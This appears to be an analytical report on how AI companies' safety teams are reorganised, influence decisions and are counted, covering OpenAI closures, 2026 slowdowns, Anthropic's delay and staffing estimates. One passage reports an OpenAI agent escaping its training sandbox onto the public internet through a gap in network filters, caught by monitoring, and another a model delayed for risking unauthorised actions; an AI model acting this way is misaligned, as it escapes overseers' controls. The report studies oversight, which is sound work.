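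Secondhand accounts soon treated the closure of Preparedness as certain. The OECD's register of AI incidents states it as fact in an entry dated two days before the denial. The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but this count omits Mission Alignment. Calcalist includes Mission Alignment but omits Superalignment. The full count is three undisputed closures (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment) plus the disputed closure of Preparedness.

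### The dismissals of October 2026

Two months later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts.

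Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no specifics, so outsiders can't judge whether the three broke a reasonable rule.

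A company can lose a function this way without closing a team. Korbak's and Balesni's work depended on contact with outsiders, and such work may shrink if their former colleagues decide that this contact is risky. The three researchers feared this chilling effect. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind's main long-term risk team has been through much less upheaval, and it continued even as work on its framework spread to other teams at Google. Google moved the AI responsibility team to global affairs but kept its staff together, almost the reverse of what happened to AGI Readiness.

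Anthropic has lost safety leaders as well. Mrinank Sharma, who headed its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He gave no specific reason for leaving, and Anthropic does not seem to have closed his team. Publicly closing a safety team would be unusually damaging for Anthropic because its business depends on its reputation for safety.

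Two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours of each other that same week. Entrepreneur links their exits to a wider tension between safety and revenue, but neither co-founder is known to have run a safety team there, so their departures are weak evidence about xAI's safety work. Neither xAI nor Meta has promoted a long-term risk team as prominently as OpenAI promoted Superalignment, so outsiders might not notice if either company broke up such a group.

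Meta and Microsoft closed teams that worked on AI ethics. Microsoft's ethics and society team had around 30 people in 2020. The company moved most of them elsewhere in a 2022 reorganisation. It laid off the remaining seven or so in March 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to work on generative AI products.

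These teams dealt mainly with fairness and harm to users, not catastrophic risk, but Microsoft's example still shows a risk of transferring staff. Most of the team kept their jobs at first, and the group that remained was then small enough to cut without much effect on the company's products.

### How a reorganisation usually goes

OpenAI's reorganisations tend to follow a similar course. The company announces a new team with a broad mandate and a well-known leader, often just after losing somebody important. Mission Alignment began on the day Murati resigned, and OpenAI settled on its three-team structure after failing to replace Willner. Within a year or two, the leader leaves or takes another job in the company. OpenAI then divides the staff among existing teams and says their work will continue. Some duties go to a new team or executive, who may lose them in the next reorganisation.

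OpenAI usually announces new teams itself, but outsiders learn from other sources when those teams are merged or dissolved. The company introduced Superalignment with a blog post and a four-year goal. News of what happened to its teams came from Brundage's announcement, Candela's LinkedIn profile, Platformer and the Financial Times. OpenAI seldom publishes who took over which duties, so a task can be dropped during a transfer without outsiders knowing that the team had ever been responsible for it.

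Preparedness differs from this pattern in that it survived the loss of two heads and a long vacancy. OpenAI then paid a very high salary for a third head.

### Integration, commercial pressure or the loss of a leader

OpenAI mostly explains these changes as integration. If that is right, people should keep doing the same work after they move, with better access to the models. Preparedness fits this explanation reasonably well, because tests for biological and cyber risks have to fit into the process of training and releasing models, and because OpenAI could say which subjects had leaders and whom those leaders reported to.

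Integration explains the other closures less well. Superalignment was a single research programme about systems that did not yet exist, and no product team needed its results. AGI Readiness told executives what the company lacked, which is hard to do from inside the departments being criticised. Google DeepMind also spread framework work across the company without disbanding the team that started it, so integration doesn't require closing a team.

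OpenAI has given this explanation before. In December 2020 it promised to integrate safety with research and product, and less than three years later it was setting up dedicated teams again. The company may simply have kept running into the weaknesses of whichever arrangement it had.

Plenty of evidence points to commercial pressure at OpenAI. In December 2025 Altman sent a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT, and researchers on projects other than language models had requests for resources refused or cut back. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes a person familiar with the company's research plans as saying that work there "becomes increasingly political" for anyone outside the central teams. By the summer of 2026 Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests" before the company sold shares to the public. Chen, however, said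 that OpenAI remained committed to long-term research and that using research in real products made it more rigorous.

However, saving on salaries can't have been the main motive. If each of Mission Alignment's seven employees cost $1 million a year, the team cost about 0.03% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of roughly $24 billion at the end of 2025. Closing the team saved even less, because OpenAI kept the staff. The company also accepted a large computing bill for monitoring its models in 2026. Computing power and executives' attention are scarcer than money for salaries, and Superalignment needed a lot of both.

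Besides safety staff, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy in summer 2026. The deputy left for health reasons and stayed on as an adviser. One of Axios' sources called the changes a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was deliberately trying to weaken safety work, though a company that reorganises everything around sales can do so unintentionally.

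The loss of a leader explains the timing of some closures. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment when both its leaders left, and AGI Readiness when Brundage did. But Achiam stayed for several months after Mission Alignment closed, and Heidecke's departure followed the merger, according to WIRED. Leike, one of Superalignment's leaders, left because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, so his departure was itself partly a result of commercial pressure.

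OpenAI replaces the leaders of some teams but not others. It spent months finding a head for Preparedness, but let Superalignment and AGI Readiness end when their leaders left. One likely reason is that OpenAI's own framework requires capability evaluations before a model is released, while OpenAI can release a model without research on superintelligence or advice about whether the world is ready for AGI. Four teams are too few to establish this. If it is right, though, alignment and governance researchers are at greater risk in the next reorganisation than the people who test for dangerous capabilities.

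## How much the teams affect company decisions

A long-term risk team that survives every reorganisation may still have little effect on its company's decisions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work for safety reasons. Their safety teams may have influenced those decisions, but companies also slow down because of a break-in, a shortage of computing power, an expected law or a chief executive's change of mind.

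### What counts as influence

A team has influence if the company does something it would not have done without the team's work. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done. If testers recommend delaying a product that isn't ready anyway, the company follows their advice, but it would have delayed the product without them. A team's influence can also be underestimated. Engineers who expect the testers to object to a missing filter may build it in advance, so a very influential team might rarely be seen to change anything.

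Outsiders have to judge a team's influence from indirect signs. The most obvious is the power to delay a model, which is stronger evidence if the team has used it against the wishes of somebody senior. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested a delay. That is good evidence about the committee, but weaker evidence about research teams, because the committee's members are directors. Another sign is early access to models, because testers can get a problem fixed if they find it during training, but can mostly only report it a week before launch.

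Freedom to publish matters because it lets a team appeal to people outside the company, and executives who know this may listen sooner. The most convincing sign of a team's influence is that the company accepts a recommendation that means giving up revenue, computing power or some of its lead over rivals, since a company can easily take anybody's advice when it sacrifices little by doing so.

A team can influence a company's decisions without having a vote. If the chief executive cancels a launch because of a tester's result, the tester has affected the company more than an adviser whose widely read memos nobody follows.

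### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI appears to have begun slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face, before it mentioned any worrying test result. Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July. In the first week of August, members of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference that the company was slowing down testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

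On 7 August, OpenAI said publicly that Astra had done well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It added that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not confirm the Critical level until 1 September, so it had slowed down before it was sure that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's internal research as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest frontier training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI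 training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so some safety researchers had lost working time too.

OpenAI did not say who made these decisions. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave much of the public explanation. Some team must have run the evaluations. The phrase "cannot rule out" had consequences only because the company's framework ties safeguards to the Critical level. The Preparedness team was assigned to lead work on that framework in 2023, so its early members may have influenced a decision almost three years later, whatever has happened to the team since.

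The order of events suggests that OpenAI would not have stopped training because of the test result alone. Altman was already talking about a training pause a week before the company disclosed its suspicion about Astra, though executives may have seen early results by then. Most likely, the attack caused the general slowdown, and the evaluation determined how cautiously OpenAI treated Astra.

OpenAI lost training time in the slowdown. It also agreed to pay for the extra computing that monitoring required, and said it would not pass this expense on to customers. It gave its staff a new power to pause training runs and evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), safety, security and research teams who receive an alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

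Under the new rule, not knowing what is going on is reason enough to stop a run. In June, by contrast, responders looked at suspicious activity in the cybersecurity evaluation and advised against stopping it. The rule's weak point is that researchers with an interest in keeping a run going help decide whether an alarm is false.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdown was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The distinction between rules and ad hoc decisions matters for judging a team's influence, because without a rule to rely on, the team can't be sure that an executive who chose to slow down in August will do so again.

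Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own.

### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got onto the public internet during a training task in which it was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filters. Beijing Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

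OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

OpenAI stopped the first run, as the August rule intended. It hasn't said who gave the order, but it might not have known about the escape without its monitoring system. There is therefore a strong case that the people who built and watched that system changed what happened, although they probably came from several teams. The company also abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned.

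Someone senior must have approved the wider pause. OpenAI explained the pause by saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had turned out to be false. The written safety case may have helped safety staff, because an executive can dismiss a vague worry more easily than a failed assumption in the company's own document.

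Safety staff most clearly influenced a decision that OpenAI announced on 28 September, while the pause was still on. The company delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

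This decision shows several of the signs. Researchers objected before the release, the head of safety explained the result in public, and the company gave something up, since Altman was due to open its annual developer conference the next day and would presumably have liked to show a new model. Beaumont doesn't say whether the researchers worked for Jain or who made the final decision.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious that month. Executives from AI companies were about to meet President Trump, and they were under pressure to answer for what their models did. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already discussed pausing jointly with rival companies at a staff meeting. Siddiqui also reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to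 its $200 plan. A company with that kind of shortage loses less by pausing its training, because it can presumably use some of the idle machines to serve customers. So Jain's staff may not have had to argue hard for a pause.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was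 moving more than 100 technical employees from the groups that push the frontier forward to alignment projects.

Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, and he named no team when he announced the delay. Alignment and security staff are the obvious candidates for having judged that the existing alignment and security weren't good enough. But Amodei also had his own reasons. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he had become convinced over a few months that companies must slow down. His first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer.

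His employees had been pressing for something similar. Fortune reported that by early September, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. People who build models can sign such a letter as well as people who test them, so it is better evidence of the workforce's influence than of a safety team's.

A model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that Anthropic's 42-day delay of a pretraining run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. One reason the effect is small is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its researchers can spend the six weeks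 finding better training methods and then use them in January, so the later run may make up much of the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei was talking about Anthropic's lead over its rivals and Lifland about the date when AI becomes dangerous. Neither figure measures the benefit Anthropic wanted. If 100 people spend those six weeks on alignment, they do 600 weeks of work, or about eleven and a half years of one person's time. How much safer that makes the next model depends on whether people new to the subject can do useful work so quickly.

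Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more than the pretraining delay. In his group's model, keeping to the wait while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Anthropic could easily drop an experiment, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when the new models were most useful.

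Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case nobody had influenced the decision. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that faking such a public pause would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. That is a fair answer to a charge of deceit, but the delay could still have simply come at a convenient time. The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic took them from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models).

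Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

### Publishing limits, a weaker promise and an unanswered proposal

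Miles Brundage, who led a team whose job was to advise OpenAI, said in his October 2024 resignation announcement that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. OpenAI replied that it supported his decision and expected him to have a wider impact as an independent researcher.

There was nothing improper in this, but governance researchers work mainly through published arguments. If lawyers and communications staff can soften or delay those arguments, the researchers have to persuade executives in private, where outsiders can't see whether the executives listened. His case is evidence that one senior person was constrained, and he did not say that OpenAI had rejected any particular recommendation.

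Anthropic seems to give at least some of its safety leaders more freedom to criticise it publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote publicly in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He was still in his job when Newton (2026) reported on the statement a few days later in *The AI safety vibe shift*. But being free to criticise the company does not mean being able to change its decisions. Hubinger had given similar warnings for years while Anthropic went on building more capable models.

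Anthropic's February 2026 policy, by contrast, may weaken its evaluators' influence. The company originally promised to pause if its protections fell behind. This gave evaluators considerable power, because once they found that a model had crossed a threshold, executives had to show that the protections were ready. Under the new policy, executives might weigh a warning that would once have triggered a pause against arguments about what rivals are doing.

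Anthropic defends the change with its collective action argument, and it told Axios in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. The November delay gives that claim some support, because no rule clearly required it. However, the chief executive's voluntary decision to delay does not give evaluators the right to demand another delay in the future.

The weaker policy shows that Anthropic's safety staff lacked influence only if they opposed it. Some of them may have wanted the change, either because they believed the collective action argument or because they thought an unrealistic promise was worse than a modest one.

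Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, reported that one Google DeepMind employee made a proposal about military use of the company's AI and received no answer. A company that doesn't answer can turn down an idea without giving the employee any reasons to dispute. But the proposal was about who should use Google's models and for what, which is not closely related to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team's research. The case is therefore weak evidence about that team's influence on the release of a model.

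### What ethics staff told interviewers

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied a related group in *Owning Ethics* (2019). They interviewed "ethics owners", the employees responsible for handling ethical questions across a technology company. They found that these employees had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can be trusted to work out what is right, that most problems have a technical solution, and that a company can do only what the market allows. Ethics owners were supposed to question the company's habits, but they had to do so in terms that colleagues with those habits would accept.

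The third belief is easy to recognise in the AI industry. In February, Anthropic argued that competitors' behaviour limits what a responsible company can promise. That may be correct, but a safety researcher who disagrees has to show that the company can be cautious without losing its competitive position, which is much harder than showing that a model is dangerous.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. These workers described a gap between policies, daily practice and results. A company might adopt a principle without changing how its engineers worked, and even if their work did change, the product might not improve.

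The workers faced three main obstacles. Product launches took priority over ethics. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations disrupted the relationships and knowledge the workers depended on. As a result, individuals took personal risks when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

The first and third obstacles also apply well to long-term risk teams. OpenAI's safety staff have had less and less time between releases and have been through repeated reorganisations. The problem of measurement affects some of these teams more than others. Evaluators can report that a model solved a certain share of hacking tasks and has reached a threshold in the company's framework. An alignment researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something will find that concern harder to quantify, and a governance researcher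 often has no number to report. This may be another reason evaluation work survives reorganisations better.

The finding about personal risk resembles the accounts of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, though the company denies that it fired them for raising concerns.

Safety staff also differ from ethics staff in important ways. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas ethics staff often had to convince their superiors that there was a problem at all. Californian and European laws now impose duties on frontier developers that safety staff can cite. Researchers who can train large models also find new jobs more easily than most ethics staff do, so objecting should be less frightening for them.

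Interviews are also a limited test of influence because they record how employees experience their work, which may differ from the effect it has. An employee may feel consulted but have changed nothing, or may lose an argument about one launch and never hear that an engineer remembered it and designed the next product differently.

### Resignation as protest

Employees who can't change a company's decisions from inside can resign and say why. On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Newton reports that the post had 159 million views within days.

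Coxon had spent three years at the two companies on pretraining research, which makes models more capable, and had not worked in a safety team. This probably helped him, because a safety researcher who warns about danger can seem to be defending his own field.

Seven months before Coxon's resignation, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team with his own warning, causing what Newton calls "a minor stir". Sharma was more senior in safety work than Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months. Between the two resignations, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had published its own alarming posts just before Coxon's. The difference in attention seems to be due more to timing than to who was resigning.

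Hubinger replied that Coxon was right that people at Anthropic believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, but said he thought the company was trying its best. His reply had another 41 million views, so a resignation by someone outside the safety teams gave a serving safety leader a far larger audience than he had reached on his own.

Company decisions are much harder to trace to Coxon. Within a week, the press had reported Altman's discussion of a joint pause, and Amodei had published his first essay on slowing down. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation that same week, but into the attack on Hugging Face. Siddiqui lists resignations, former researchers' warnings and disclosures about agents breaking out of their test environments among the things that came before OpenAI's change of tone. But Altman had said in July that the industry might have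 to pace itself, and staff had been signing their letter since then, so Coxon can't have given executives the idea of slowing down, though he may have made it harder for them to back away from it.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the researcher's job. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses some ability to build more powerful models, which is at least a small step towards what Coxon wanted. A safety researcher's departure instead removes somebody who would have objected to the next risky decision. Leike's resignation in 2024 drew a lot of attention to OpenAI's priorities, but the company still closed his team.

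Departures can affect a company more slowly, through recruitment. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that loses researchers over safety has a commercial reason to change, at least while those researchers are scarce. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies that hear about it.

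## How outsiders count the staff and why the counts disagree

Published estimates of how many people work on safety at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200, although the lowest and highest were made within nine months of each other. Both come from people who know the field, and neither is obviously wrong. A change of definition can easily affect the count more than a real change in staff, so anyone using these estimates to judge whether a company is growing or shrinking its long-term risk teams needs to know how they were made.

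### The 2025 survey of the field

The lowest figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong that tried to count everyone working on AI safety anywhere. It estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. These are its entries for frontier developers:

| Developer | Technical safety (FTE) | Governance (FTE) |
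|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | No entry |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | No entry |

xAI and Microsoft have no entries at all. A missing entry is not the same as zero, and Anthropic certainly has people who work on governance.

For each organisation, the survey's author looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, the author also read research agendas and estimated how many people were carrying them out.

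LinkedIn profiles, author lists and research agendas can all mislead outsiders who try to count staff. Anthropic's technical staff all share one job title, so their profiles may not show who works on long-term risk. A paper's author list may include a colleague who helped for a week, while an engineer who spends all year building monitors may never publish anything. A research agenda describes what a team would like to do, and its length doesn't indicate the team's size.

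Readers soon suggested corrections. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, at least a third more than the survey's figure. Another was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small and asked who had been counted. The author replied that the survey included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and accepted that its counts might be too low for companies that had grown quickly. The survey could also miss many staff who work on safety only part of the time. A third reader pointed out that Apart Research, a nonprofit, appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, and the author removed the duplicate.

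A reader suggested a more general correction after comparing the survey with the same author's 2022 survey. The earlier survey gave a figure of fewer than 50 technical safety researchers for 2016, while the new one gave more than 100 for the same year. The reader suspected that the author kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that was still happening, the true figures for 2025 were probably 50 to 100% higher than the published ones.

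The author agreed that the new survey covered more organisations, but gave a second reason for the difference. The 2022 survey assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 survey assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it is now, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. Some of the extra people in the 2025 survey's count for 2016 therefore come from this assumption, and the reader's correction is probably too large. The correction also fits small organisations better than big ones, because a survey can miss a university group altogether but would not miss OpenAI. With a company that size, the difficulty is deciding which of its thousands of employees to include.

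### Olson's 3.4%

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much larger count, which she called "a rough estimate" of how the companies are staffed. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

Olson's figures have circulated mostly second-hand. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary of her column, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat adds that she did not disclose how she counted or define "safety", although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

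Olson complains in her opening paragraphs that the technology makes errors, has had little real-world testing and has harmed people's mental health. Trust and safety staff deal with harms like these, so her count probably includes at least some of them. If so, 3.4% is too high an estimate of the share of staff working on catastrophic risk.

Mentat also reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but doesn't make clear whether Olson was the source. If she was, that leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, about 2.4 times the 70 technical staff the 2025 survey gave them. For OpenAI, her count would be 13 times the survey's. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain such an uneven gap. Either OpenAI has unusually many people in jobs that Olson counted and the survey didn't, or the survey's guess for OpenAI was especially low.

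The percentage also depends on the size of the whole workforce, which outsiders don't know exactly either. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). The following month, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about Olson's second column, gave the figure as about 1,500. If Anthropic had 100 safety staff, they would be 5% of the workforce by the first estimate and nearly 7% by the second.

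The percentage of staff working on safety is harder to calculate for Google, because its safety work extends well beyond DeepMind. Anyone who counts safety staff across Google should arguably divide by the whole company's workforce, which Olson put at 183,000, and almost any count would then round to zero percent. Counting only DeepMind's safety staff and dividing by DeepMind's workforce gives a more sensible percentage but leaves out many of the people who do the work.

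Averages also can't show differences between companies, as Mentat points out. Intelligibberish put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 in March. If 200 of them worked on safety, the share was 4.4%, compared with about 2.7% for the other three companies together. Two or three people would be a tiny fraction of xAI's staff, so the combined figure of 3.4% makes its safety effort look far larger than it was.

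### Fifteen or two hundred at OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, gave similar evidence in court in May 2026, during the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a copy of live coverage of the trial, reports that he went through the company's safety groups one by one:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations;
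- Preparedness, which deals with the framework of the same name;
- alignment, which helps to train models to behave in line with human values;
- model policy, which develops the model spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave;
- other teams that carry out investigations.

Kolter's figure is more than 13 times the survey's. The survey dates from September 2025, so growth might explain some of the difference. At the 21% annual growth the survey found for the technical field as a whole, a team of 15 would have grown to about 17 by May. If OpenAI had doubled the team in those eight months, it would have grown faster than the company planned to expand overall, but would still have had only 30 people. To reach 200 by hiring alone, the team would have had to double about every two months.

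Mistakes in the survey could explain more of the gap. If the harshest reader was right, OpenAI had 30 technical safety staff in 2025. Adding the survey's 10 governance staff makes 40. Doubling that to allow for growth gives a generous estimate of 80, which still leaves 120 of Kolter's 200 people unexplained.

Different definitions probably account for most of those 120. The survey was meant to find teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety. Someone who maintains a filter, drafts rules for the model's behaviour or investigates a suspicious account would probably not have qualified, but all of them fit Kolter's list. His description is closer to how OpenAI organises the work, while the survey's definition is closer to what many researchers mean by AI safety.

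An older count supports this reading. In August 2024, a former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that about 16 people there were still working on AGI safety, almost the same as the survey's 15 a year later. Both numbers seem to cover a small core of researchers concerned with very capable future systems. The two counts may not be independent, though, because the earlier number was in the press and could easily have influenced the survey.

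Kolter's figure also has weaknesses. He is an outside director, so he presumably got it from the company, and he gave no breakdown by team. He also said that other teams had taken over some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and it isn't clear whether the 200 includes the people doing that research. Mentat reported a matching figure in March, but this supports Kolter's figure only if the two came from different sources, and both could have come from the same person at OpenAI.

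OpenAI therefore probably had well over 15 and well under 200 people whose main job was to reduce catastrophic risk in early 2026. A breakdown of the 200 by team would narrow this range more than any further LinkedIn search.

The choice of figure also affects how much of the field's work people think the companies do. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed 85 of the 604 people then doing technical safety work, or 14%. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373, and changing nothing else, raises the companies' share to 42%. A funder deciding whether to support independent research could conclude from the first figure that most safety work already happens outside the companies, and from the second that the companies do nearly half of it.

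### A company of 1,000 people

An invented example shows how much definitions can matter even when everyone has perfect information. A company has 1,000 employees. Twenty work on alignment, 30 on evaluation and interpretability, 60 on safeguards, and 90 on trust and safety. Another 40 people in research and product teams spend half their time on safety, which makes 20 full-time equivalents. These are some of the answers an outsider could give to the question of how many people work on safety:

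| What the outsider includes | Full-time equivalents | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 20 | 2% |
| Evaluation and interpretability as well | 50 | 5% |
| Safeguards as well | 110 | 11% |
| Trust and safety as well | 200 | 20% |
| Half-time contributors as well | 220 | 22% |

The largest answer is 11 times the smallest, a gap nearly as large as the disagreement about OpenAI. All five are correct, and each suits a different purpose. The first is best for judging how many people work on controlling future systems that are smarter than humans. The third is better for judging how well the company can stop a terrorist from using its current model, because it includes the staff who build the filters. The fifth best shows how much labour the company devotes to safety in general, but quoting it as the number of people working on catastrophic risk would be badly misleading.

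Outsiders can use the same definition and still get different figures. Counting each half-time contributor as a whole person gives 240 instead of 220. Someone who thinks sales staff are irrelevant may also divide by the number of researchers instead of all employees. If 400 of the 1,000 employees do research, the alignment, evaluation and interpretability staff are 5% of the company but 12.5% of its researchers.

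In 2026, for example, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs. The 2025 survey's figure for technical safety staff at DeepMind was 30. The move would have left a narrow count of DeepMind's staff unchanged but cut a broad count, covering both groups, from 120 to 30, even though no one had necessarily lost a job or changed what they were working on.

Growth can also reduce the percentage. If the invented company hires another 1,000 people, all for sales and products, the safety share falls from 22% to 11% even though the same people are doing the same safety work. Whether the fall matters depends on what the new staff do. Extra salespeople may not make the models more dangerous, but they may bring in customers whose use of the models needs monitoring.

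AI companies have sometimes more than doubled or tripled their staff within a year. The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of the year, and that OpenAI had grown from 375 in February to 770. A team that stayed at 20 people would have fallen from 24% of Anthropic's staff to 7% over that period. Counts of safety staff also go out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects, two and a half times the total technical safety staff that the survey had counted there 14 months earlier.

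### After the company dissolves two teams

Suppose the invented company closes its alignment group and its evaluation and interpretability group, moves all 50 people into research and product teams, and announces that their work will continue. Before the change, an outsider could find 200 people in named teams. Afterwards, the outsider could find only the 60 safeguards staff and the 90 trust and safety staff.

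| What the 50 people do after the move | Actual safety work (FTE) | Staff in named safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| All keep working on safety full-time | 220 | 150 |
| All spend half their time on it | 195 | 150 |
| All stop | 170 | 150 |

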